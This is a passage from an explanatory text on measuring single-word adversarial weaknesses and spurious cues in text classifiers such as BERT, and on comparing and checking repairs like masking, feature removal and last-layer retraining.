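Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measure the weakness for every word in a classifier's vocabulary. They replace one word of a text with the word they are testing, try this at every position, and check whether any of the resulting texts gets a wrong prediction. The word's flip capability, κ (kappa), is the share of correctly classified texts that it can flip:

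κ(w) = (correctly classified texts that w can flip) / (all correctly classified texts)

The classifier's robustness, ρ (rho), is one minus the average κ over the vocabulary:

ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over all words w

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with κ values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so ρ is 0.8. Counting gives the same answer. Ten texts and three words make 30 text-word pairs. The words flip 4, 1 and 1 of the texts, so 24 of the 30 pairs, or 80%, don't flip.

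Xu and colleagues computed exact values for BERT classifiers on two datasets. This took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news articles in four topics and 115 hours for film reviews.

| | News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that 95% of words can flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of texts that the top 0.1% of words can flip | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

The average κ was therefore about 9% for news and 16% for film reviews. A κ of 10% for a single word would be close to average on the news data, even though it sounds alarming.

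Ordinary words probably get high κ values largely because each substitution removes a word from the text. If "great" is the only praise in a sentence, replacing it with "table" removes the opinion, and so would almost any other replacement. A text counts as flipped if the substitution changes the prediction at any position, so there are many chances for this to happen in every text. An insertion test avoids the problem because it leaves the original text intact.

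Because ρ is an average over thousands of words, it can hide the most dangerous ones. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a word that flips every text lowers ρ by only 0.005 percentage points. An analyst worried about deliberate misuse should look at the words with the highest κ, since an attacker would choose them.

An analyst can test just the top-ranked words instead of the whole vocabulary. Testing 20 words at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts takes 600,000 classifier runs, or 3.6 million if she adds 100 random words for comparison. Testing 20,000 words the same way would take 600 million.

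The texts should not come from the classifier's training data. Xu and colleagues also estimated ρ with a faster method that skips replacements unlikely to work, so it tends to miss some flips. For BERT on film reviews, this estimate was 86.4% on training texts but 77.2% on test texts.

### When the right label changes too

A high κ can come from a real weakness. Xu and colleagues found that a classifier repeatedly labelled business articles as technology news after "online" was inserted. These are errors, because a report on a retailer's profits is still business news when it contains the word "online".

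But κ includes every flip, even when the new prediction is correct. Changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" ought to flip the prediction, so "dreadful" would have a high κ even for a perfect sentiment classifier. κ also includes flips in altered texts that no longer make sense. It therefore overstates how easily single words mislead the classifier, probably more for sentiment than for news topics, where one word seldom decides the right label.

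Other tests that swap words have the same problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) counts a failure whenever a swap raises a text's score. It notes that many of the swaps counted as failures may make sense in context, so a small rise in the score may not be a fault.

Xu and colleagues asked human readers whether the original label still applied to some altered texts, which had been selected using automatic measures of fluency and closeness in meaning to the original. Readers said it did in 87% of the judgements for news and 93% for film reviews. The flips used to calculate κ are not filtered in this way, so the original label probably still applies to a smaller share of them.

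To correct for this, the analyst can have people read a sample of the flipped texts. If a word has a κ of 0.40 and readers find that the right label stayed the same in 35 of 50 flipped texts, the word causes a real error in about 0.70 × 0.40, or 0.28, of all texts. With only 50 texts checked, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.32. She should show readers the most natural flipped version of each text, because otherwise she may dismiss a text that the word could have flipped without changing the text's meaning.

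### Words that matter and words that mislead

A word may influence how the classifier labels texts that already contain it, mislead the classifier when added to other texts, or both. An appendix to the first version of *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) compares these effects for the ten words with the highest κ in each dataset. For each word, the researchers removed it from 1,000 training texts and inserted it into 1,000 texts that did not contain it.

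In the news data, seven of the ten words were related to technology. "Linux", an operating system, had a κ of 49%, so it could flip the classifier's prediction for almost half of the articles. Yet removing the high-κ words from articles that contained them hardly affected accuracy, presumably because those articles also mention software or computers.

In the film reviews, most of the ten words were negative, such as "never", and removing them lowered accuracy more. Part of this drop is reasonable, because removing "never" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Accuracy still stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. Inserting the words into other texts severely lowered accuracy in both datasets.

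A deletion test could therefore make "Linux" look unimportant, even though an insertion test would show that it is one of the classifier's worst weaknesses. Conversely, removing "thought" from a disappointed review of a toy may change the prediction, but adding a neutral sentence with "thought" to another review might have no effect.

The anchors behind Mor and colleagues' ranking show that a word can keep the classifier's prediction from changing, but only in documents already assigned to the predicted class. The insertion test measures whether the word can also outweigh the evidence in a document of the opposite class.

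The difference also affects the choice of repair. Reducing the influence of "Linux", for instance by retraining on texts with single-word changes, should lower accuracy only slightly because articles about Linux contain other evidence of their topic. Suppressing "never" is riskier because some reviews depend on it for their meaning.

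## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Deleting the suspicious word is one of several possible repairs once the analyst knows what kind of fault she has found. In the invented forum data, 180 of the 200 comments containing "Velmoran" are toxic, and the staff could break the link between the word and toxicity in at least three ways. They could drop 160 of the toxic comments, which leaves 20 of each kind but discards most examples of abuse against Velmorans. They could find and label 160 more harmless comments that mention Velmorans. Or they could copy each comment, changing the nationality and keeping the label.

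The third option takes the least work, and *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) cites earlier studies in which swapping gendered words this way reduced gender bias. But here 90% of the copies would also be toxic, so the classifier might learn to treat any nationality as a sign of toxicity. Swapping nationalities would then show no gap, so the staff should also test harmless comments that name no nationality.

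The table matches the main repairs to diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text such as headers gives the label away | Delete it everywhere | A rule that finds it | A lower score on the old test set |
| A word goes with a label because of how people collected the texts | Collect or rebalance texts | New labelled texts, or enough old ones to drop some | Labelling work or lost examples |
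| Swapping names changes predictions | Add counterfactual edits to the training set | Rewrites with checked labels | May spread the bias to other names |
| Single changed words flip predictions | Train on texts with changed words | More training time | Some altered texts get wrong labels |
| Internal features react to irrelevant phrases | Switch the features off | Access to the network and people to judge the features | Useful phrases may go too |
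| The network gives a cue too much weight in its last layer | Retrain that layer on balanced groups | Group labels, or rules that replace them | Some average accuracy |
| Training distorts what the network knows about a word | Limit how far training can change the network | Control over training | Keeps any bias from pretraining |
| The fault only matters for some texts | Restrict the classifier's use | Someone to enforce the limit | Fewer texts covered |
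| The word is genuine | Leave it alone | A written rule for what counts as genuine | None, if the diagnosis is right |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because they involve no retraining. The education classifier that treats "wheelbase" as a sign of shared understanding could stay as it is if schools use it only for the lesson about vehicles. Removing "broke" from toy reviews would probably make the classifier worse at recognising complaints.

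### Repairing the newsgroup classifier

Three papers report repairs to classifiers trained on the newsgroup posts, where header words like "Posting" and "Host" separated atheism from Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting the headers wasn't enough, because the classifier then picked up the names of people who posted a lot. Names are harder to remove because they can occur anywhere, and a rule that deleted every name would also delete "Jesus".

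They therefore removed many of the unhelpful features by hand. Accuracy on the outside test set of 819 web pages per class rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, which means about 190 more pages were classified correctly. Accuracy on newsgroup posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%.

They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test whether people without machine-learning experience could do the cleaning. Each worker saw ten posts, with the ten words that LIME scored as most important in each, and marked words for deletion. The workers didn't know the web pages existed.

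In the first round, ten workers each marked words to remove, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker without those words. Five new workers then examined each of the ten classifiers, which gave 50 classifiers after the second round and 250 after the third. Each final classifier was the work of three people, who spent just under 11 minutes on it in total.

The cleaning improved average accuracy on the web pages. It worked better when a program chose posts whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible than when it chose them at random. Workers removed an average of 200 words with the chosen posts and 157 with the random ones. At least half of the workers selected 174 of the 200, and all of them selected 68. So the workers agreed fairly well on what to delete, although agreement alone doesn't show that they were right.

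### Removing texts or internal features

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a blunter repair in their paper on GrASP, the library that finds patterns in text. They looked for patterns that separated Christianity from two other classes, atheism and miscellaneous religion. They read the 133 patterns that were right at least 75% of the time and marked 40 as irrelevant, including names such as "Keith", general words such as "cheers" and "recent", and combinations of punctuation marks. They then removed every training post that matched any of the 40.

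This also shrinks the training set, so they compared the result with a classifier trained on an equally large sample of the original posts. Over five runs, average accuracy on the web pages was 72.5% with the filtered posts and 67.4% with the sample. The standard deviations were 6 and 3 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The gain of about 5 points is suggestive but could be due to chance.

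The equal-sized sample is a good control for the choice of posts. But an analyst would otherwise train on all the posts, so the comparison understates the loss from the repair. The method discards a post signed off with "cheers" even if it contains a good argument about religion.

FIND removes parts of the network instead. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used a convolutional neural network that computed 30 internal features from each text. Each feature reacts to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, they drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly.

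Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the feature supported in the network, the researchers switched the feature off. In symbols, the repaired network computes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f contains the 30 features, W their weights for each class and b the constants. Q contains a 1 for every connection that stays on and a 0 for every one that is off, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. Finally, the researchers retrained the remaining weights in this last layer on the original data.

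For the newsgroup task, they switched off an average of 14.33 features per network across three networks. Macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The atheism class improved most, by about 15 points. Many of the strongest words for that class had been names like "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider", while the features that stayed on detected words like "atheists" and "science".

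| Repair | Measure | Newsgroup posts, before and after | Web pages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing features by hand | Accuracy | 94.0 → 88.6 | 57.3 → 69.0 |
| Removing posts with GrASP | Accuracy | 81.0 → 80.0 | 67.4 → 72.5 |
| Switching off features with FIND | Macro F1 | 85.3 → 82.8 | 73.1 → 79.9 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the classifiers differ and the GrASP experiment used a different set of classes. But all three repairs lowered the score on newsgroup posts, so an analyst without the web pages would have had reason to reject them all.

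When nearly half of the features are switched off, it matters whether people can judge features from their word clouds. In a separate test on restaurant reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off the ten features that workers rated lowest, and the score rose slightly. Switching off the ten rated highest lowered the score much more than switching off the middle ten. On product reviews, though, switching off even the lowest-rated features lowered the score slightly.

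The method also requires more human answers for larger networks. With ten answers per word cloud, 30 features require 300 answers, while the 768 features of the smaller standard BERT would require 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off whole attention units in that case. Their results for LSTMs were less promising, perhaps because the word clouds didn't describe the LSTM features accurately.

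### When a feature mixes the cue with the evidence

FIND can also make a bias worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried it on two tasks with gender bias and told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class.

The first task was to classify short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. With an average of 11.33 features turned off, a measure of the gap between men's and women's error rates fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for surgeons mistaken for nurses, and from 0.338 to 0.149 for nurses mistaken for surgeons.

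The second task was to detect abusive tweets, using data in which harmless texts about women often get flagged. The repair increased the bias, both on those tweets and on a separate set of Wikipedia comments. Many features reacted to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers reasonably judged these phrases abusive, so the features stayed on. With 12 of the 30 features turned off, the network may have relied more on the ones that reacted to both abuse and mentions of women.

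One annotator then went through the clouds again and switched off the 18 of 30 features that had gendered words, abusive or not. This reduced the bias on every measure except false alarms on Wikipedia, which stayed about the same. Macro F1 fell by 4% on the tweets and 1% on the Wikipedia comments.

An analyst with a word-impact ranking could make the same mistake as the workers if she judged phrases instead of words. In that phrase, "terrible" is the evidence and "girls" should be irrelevant. Removing a feature that responds to both words would also remove the useful response to "terrible", so in this case it would probably be better to add harmless texts about women to the training data.

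### Masking spurious words

Annotators confirmed which words were spurious, and Wang and colleagues then masked those words in the training texts, the test texts, or both. The classifier has to be retrained only if the training texts are changed.

The effects on reviews from other domains were small. Masking the training texts raised accuracy from 71.45% to 72.82% for a classifier trained on kitchen products and tested on films, and from 73.05% to 74.08% for one trained on electronics and tested on films. Accuracy for the other four combinations changed by between −0.17 and +0.38 points. Masking only the test texts had little effect, slightly lowering accuracy in four of the six cases.

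They also looked at kitchen reviews that contained a spurious word and that the original classifier had got wrong. The classifier trained on masked texts got 0.24 of these right. This must be a fraction rather than a percentage, because 0.24% of so few reviews would be less than one review. The repair therefore fixed about a quarter of these mistakes, but it must have introduced about as many mistakes as it fixed, because accuracy on all the reviews with spurious words was 99.15% both before and after.

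The results for gender need similar care. These are the accuracies, in percent, for telling surgeons from other physicians:

| Masked texts | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking only the training texts nearly closed the gap, and Wang and colleagues conclude that mitigation makes the model fairer. But the gap closed because accuracy fell by about seven points for women, and it didn't rise for men. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, fell from 94.02% to 92.40%. Masking both sets of texts is more attractive, since men gained 0.44 points and women lost the same amount, but it still left a gap of 4.60 points.

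### Training on texts with changed words

For an adversarial weakness, the analyst can show the classifier altered texts during training. *Single Word Change is All You Need* describes three ways of making them, each of which changes one word and keeps the original label:

- Replace a random word with another random word.
- Use gradients to find the replacement most likely to cause a mistake.
- Insert a word that is much more common in other classes, in place of a random one.

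In each training step, half of the texts get the second treatment. The rest are a random mixture of original texts and texts given the first or third treatment.

Averaged over four datasets, the training raised robustness (ρ, the share of text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the prediction) by 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT. The success rate of single-word attacks fell by 30.4 and 21.2 points, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually fell by less than one point. The training also helped against attacks that can change several words, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

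Those values of ρ come from training texts. On test texts the gains were smaller, at 8.7 and 8.4 points, and the attacks still succeeded on an average of 57% of texts for BERT and 64% for DistilBERT. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the success rate didn't fall (73.2% before and 73.4% after), even though ρ on the training texts had reached 99.8%. The attack chooses among the 50 most damaging words, so an analyst should measure its success rate as well as ρ.

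Some of the altered texts must also have the wrong label. "Dreadful" is presumably much more common in negative reviews, so the third method could replace "wonderful" with it and leave the review labelled positive. The classifier would then learn to ignore a genuine word. This seems to have reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, but for sentiment it would be sensible to exclude genuine words from the list of replacements.

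### Retraining the last layer

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several repairs using the rules that UNMASK had found. For each rule, they divided the training examples by label and by whether the rule matched. On Civil Comments, this gives four groups, including toxic comments with a religious keyword and harmless comments without one. They then took the same number of examples from each group and pooled the selected examples across all the rules.

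The table shows worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments, in percent. The 16 groups are the toxic and the harmless comments about each of the eight labelled groups of people.

| Repair | How it works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| Last-layer retraining | Freezes the rest of the network and retrains the last layer on the balanced examples | 71.84 | 72.12 |
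| Full retraining | Trains the whole network on the balanced examples | 67.03 | 71.78 |
| SCER | Discourages the network from using internal directions linked to a cue, and gives priority to the worst group | 67.06 | 67.57 |
| Product of experts | Trains the network together with a small model that sees only the cues, so that the network learns what the small model can't predict | 65.96 | 64.88 |
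| Weighted product of experts | Does the same but gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label | 64.66 | 61.81 |
| LEACE | Erases the directions in the network's representation that reveal the cues | 65.41 | 64.55 |

Last-layer retraining did best for both networks. An earlier study that used human-written labels instead of UNMASK's rules got 70.1% with the same repair. For BERT, average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%, or 160 more mistakes per 10,000 comments.

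The rules probably account for only part of the gain. Last-layer retraining still reached 64.80% with groups based on the insults that topped the PMI list, and 68.19% with a statistical filter on the PMI words. One likely reason is that the balanced examples are about half toxic, while most of the original comments are harmless. A classifier retrained on the balanced examples should flag more comments, including more of the toxic ones that had made up the worst group. The analyst can test this explanation by lowering the original classifier's threshold until it flags as many comments as the repaired one, then comparing their worst groups.

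### Why inference needed a different repair

The ranking was different on natural language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words are a poor guide to whether one sentence follows from the other. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both sentences use the same words.

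The weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from about 52.4% to 65.0%. Since guessing between "follows" and "doesn't follow" would give 50%, the unrepaired network was relying almost entirely on the shared words. The repair lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started from 74.5% on HANS and gained only 4.1 points. BERT's accuracy on SNLI barely changed (80.09% before, 80.04% after), perhaps because SNLI has many of the same artefacts as MNLI.

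Last-layer retraining worked best on Civil Comments, but on natural language inference it did no better than no repair, and it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points. LEACE lowered that score by about 15 points. JTT trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples that the first one got wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava used it only for natural language inference because BERT made too few training errors on Civil Comments.

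Their explanation is that a frozen network can't change how it handles sentence-structure patterns spread over three labels. This seems plausible. For toxicity, the network may already represent insults and group names separately, in which case the last layer only has to give the names less weight. The example with the judge and the lawyer depends on who thanked whom. If the earlier layers don't encode that in a usable form, no choice of weights in the last layer can recover it.

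Chew and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the fault can lie in the earlier layers. They trained RoBERTa on the filtered Amazon reviews, in which every review with "movie" was negative and every review with "book" was positive. They tested it on reviews with the same bias and on unfiltered reviews that contained at least one of those words.

| Training | Biased reviews | Unfiltered reviews with "movie" or "book" |
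|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Last layer retrained on 5% of the unfiltered set | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Last layer retrained on the whole unfiltered set | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Only the last layer trained, on filtered reviews | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty for changing the network | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Whole network trained on unfiltered reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

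Even after the last layer was retrained on the whole unfiltered set, accuracy stayed 6.7 points below that of a network trained on unfiltered reviews from the start, so the earlier layers must have caused part of the loss. But the retraining recovered about five-sixths of the lost accuracy, and 5% of the data was enough for most of that recovery. This makes it a reasonable first repair to try.

The last two methods before the bottom row stop the damage from occurring and need no unfiltered training data. The penalty adds the squared difference between each weight and its pretrained value to the quantity that training minimises:

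penalty = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a weight in the network and θᵢ⁰ is its value before training. Prompt tuning leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains only a short series of extra inputs and the last layer.

The analyst has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Chew and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20,000 and found that those that improved accuracy on unfiltered reviews generally reduced it on biased ones. She would therefore need some unbiased examples after all to choose well. The penalty also preserves whatever the network learned in pretraining, so it is the wrong repair if the bias came from pretraining.

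### Fewer false alarms but more missed abuse

The product of experts' results depended on which cues it received. BERT's worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments was 65.96% with UNMASK's rules and 69.34% with the list of insults. The rules helped with harmless comments about the eight groups but hurt with toxic ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava think the rules suppressed the link between group names and toxicity more heavily. That affects both harmless and abusive comments. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a repair subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of toxicity whenever a comment names a group. A harmless comment's probability of toxicity drops from 0.60 to 0.36, so the classifier no longer flags it. An abusive comment without any obvious insult drops from 0.65 to 0.41, so the classifier misses it.

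The small model causes this suppression during training. It predicts "toxic" from the group name, so the main network gains little from learning the same association. But a network that ignores who is being targeted will miss abuse like "they are vermin", which depends on who "they" are.

Which version is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a moderator reviews every flagged comment, an extra false alarm adds a minute of work, and missed abuse may matter more. If the forum hides flagged comments automatically, members of the group have harmless posts hidden.

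### Repairing a cue that the classifier doesn't seem to use

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied repairs to a BERT classifier for IMDB film reviews, using the sentiment words that UNMASK had found in the data but not confirmed in the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.07% to 91.85% with last-layer retraining and to 92.04% with the product of experts.

They take this as support for testing whether a classifier uses a cue before repairing it. The repairs brought no benefit, which fits that advice. But they measured accuracy in a single training run and on reviews from the same collection, where even a successful repair may show no benefit, as in the newsgroup experiments. The figures therefore show that the repairs were nearly harmless here, but provide little evidence about whether BERT relied on the words.

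On Civil Comments, leaving out the one rule that failed the stricter test for BERT raised worst-group accuracy from 70.67% to 71.84% with last-layer retraining. This result also favours testing first, but the 1.17-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs, which was 1.94 points. The better reason to test first may be that repairs take work and can remove genuine evidence.

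### Checking the repaired classifier

The analyst should first recompute the ranking with the same documents, scoring method and formula. The old word should now rank lower, but she should pay at least as much attention to words that have risen. In the forum, "islander" or "ferry" might take the place of "Velmoran" if many of the abusive comments also contained them. Since rankings also change by chance, she can retrain the unrepaired classifier with a few different random seeds to see whether the same words rise without the repair.

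Masking can create a new cue. If a mask token replaces "spielberg" in every training sentence, the token takes on the name's association with positive reviews. Using the same token for many spurious words should dilute the effect, because some of those words are associated with negative labels. It is still worth checking the token's position in the new ranking, so the stop-word filter mustn't remove it.

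After repairing a classifier, its developer should repeat the test that revealed the fault, using new sentences. Suppose a forum's staff add 500 harmless sentences about Velmorans to the training set. The gap between nationalities might then shrink from 0.25 to 0.02 on those sentences, but only to 0.15 on sentences that somebody else wrote. The staff should judge the repair by the second figure. They should also test abusive comments and report each group's accuracy as well as the gap, because a gap can shrink when the classifier simply gets worse for one group, such as women.

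She also needs texts from outside the original collection, preferably two sets. If she tries seven repairs and picks the one that scores best on the first set, that score will probably be a little too high, so she should report its score on the second. Several training runs also help, because they make her less likely to pick a repair that did well by chance. On HANS, the weighted product of experts beat the plain version by 1.15 points for BERT, but both had standard deviations above 4 points over three runs, so this result is not a good reason to prefer either.

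If new cues keep appearing, as the posters' names did after the headers, deleting words one at a time may never remove them all. Her time would then probably be better spent gathering a few hundred labelled texts from a different source.
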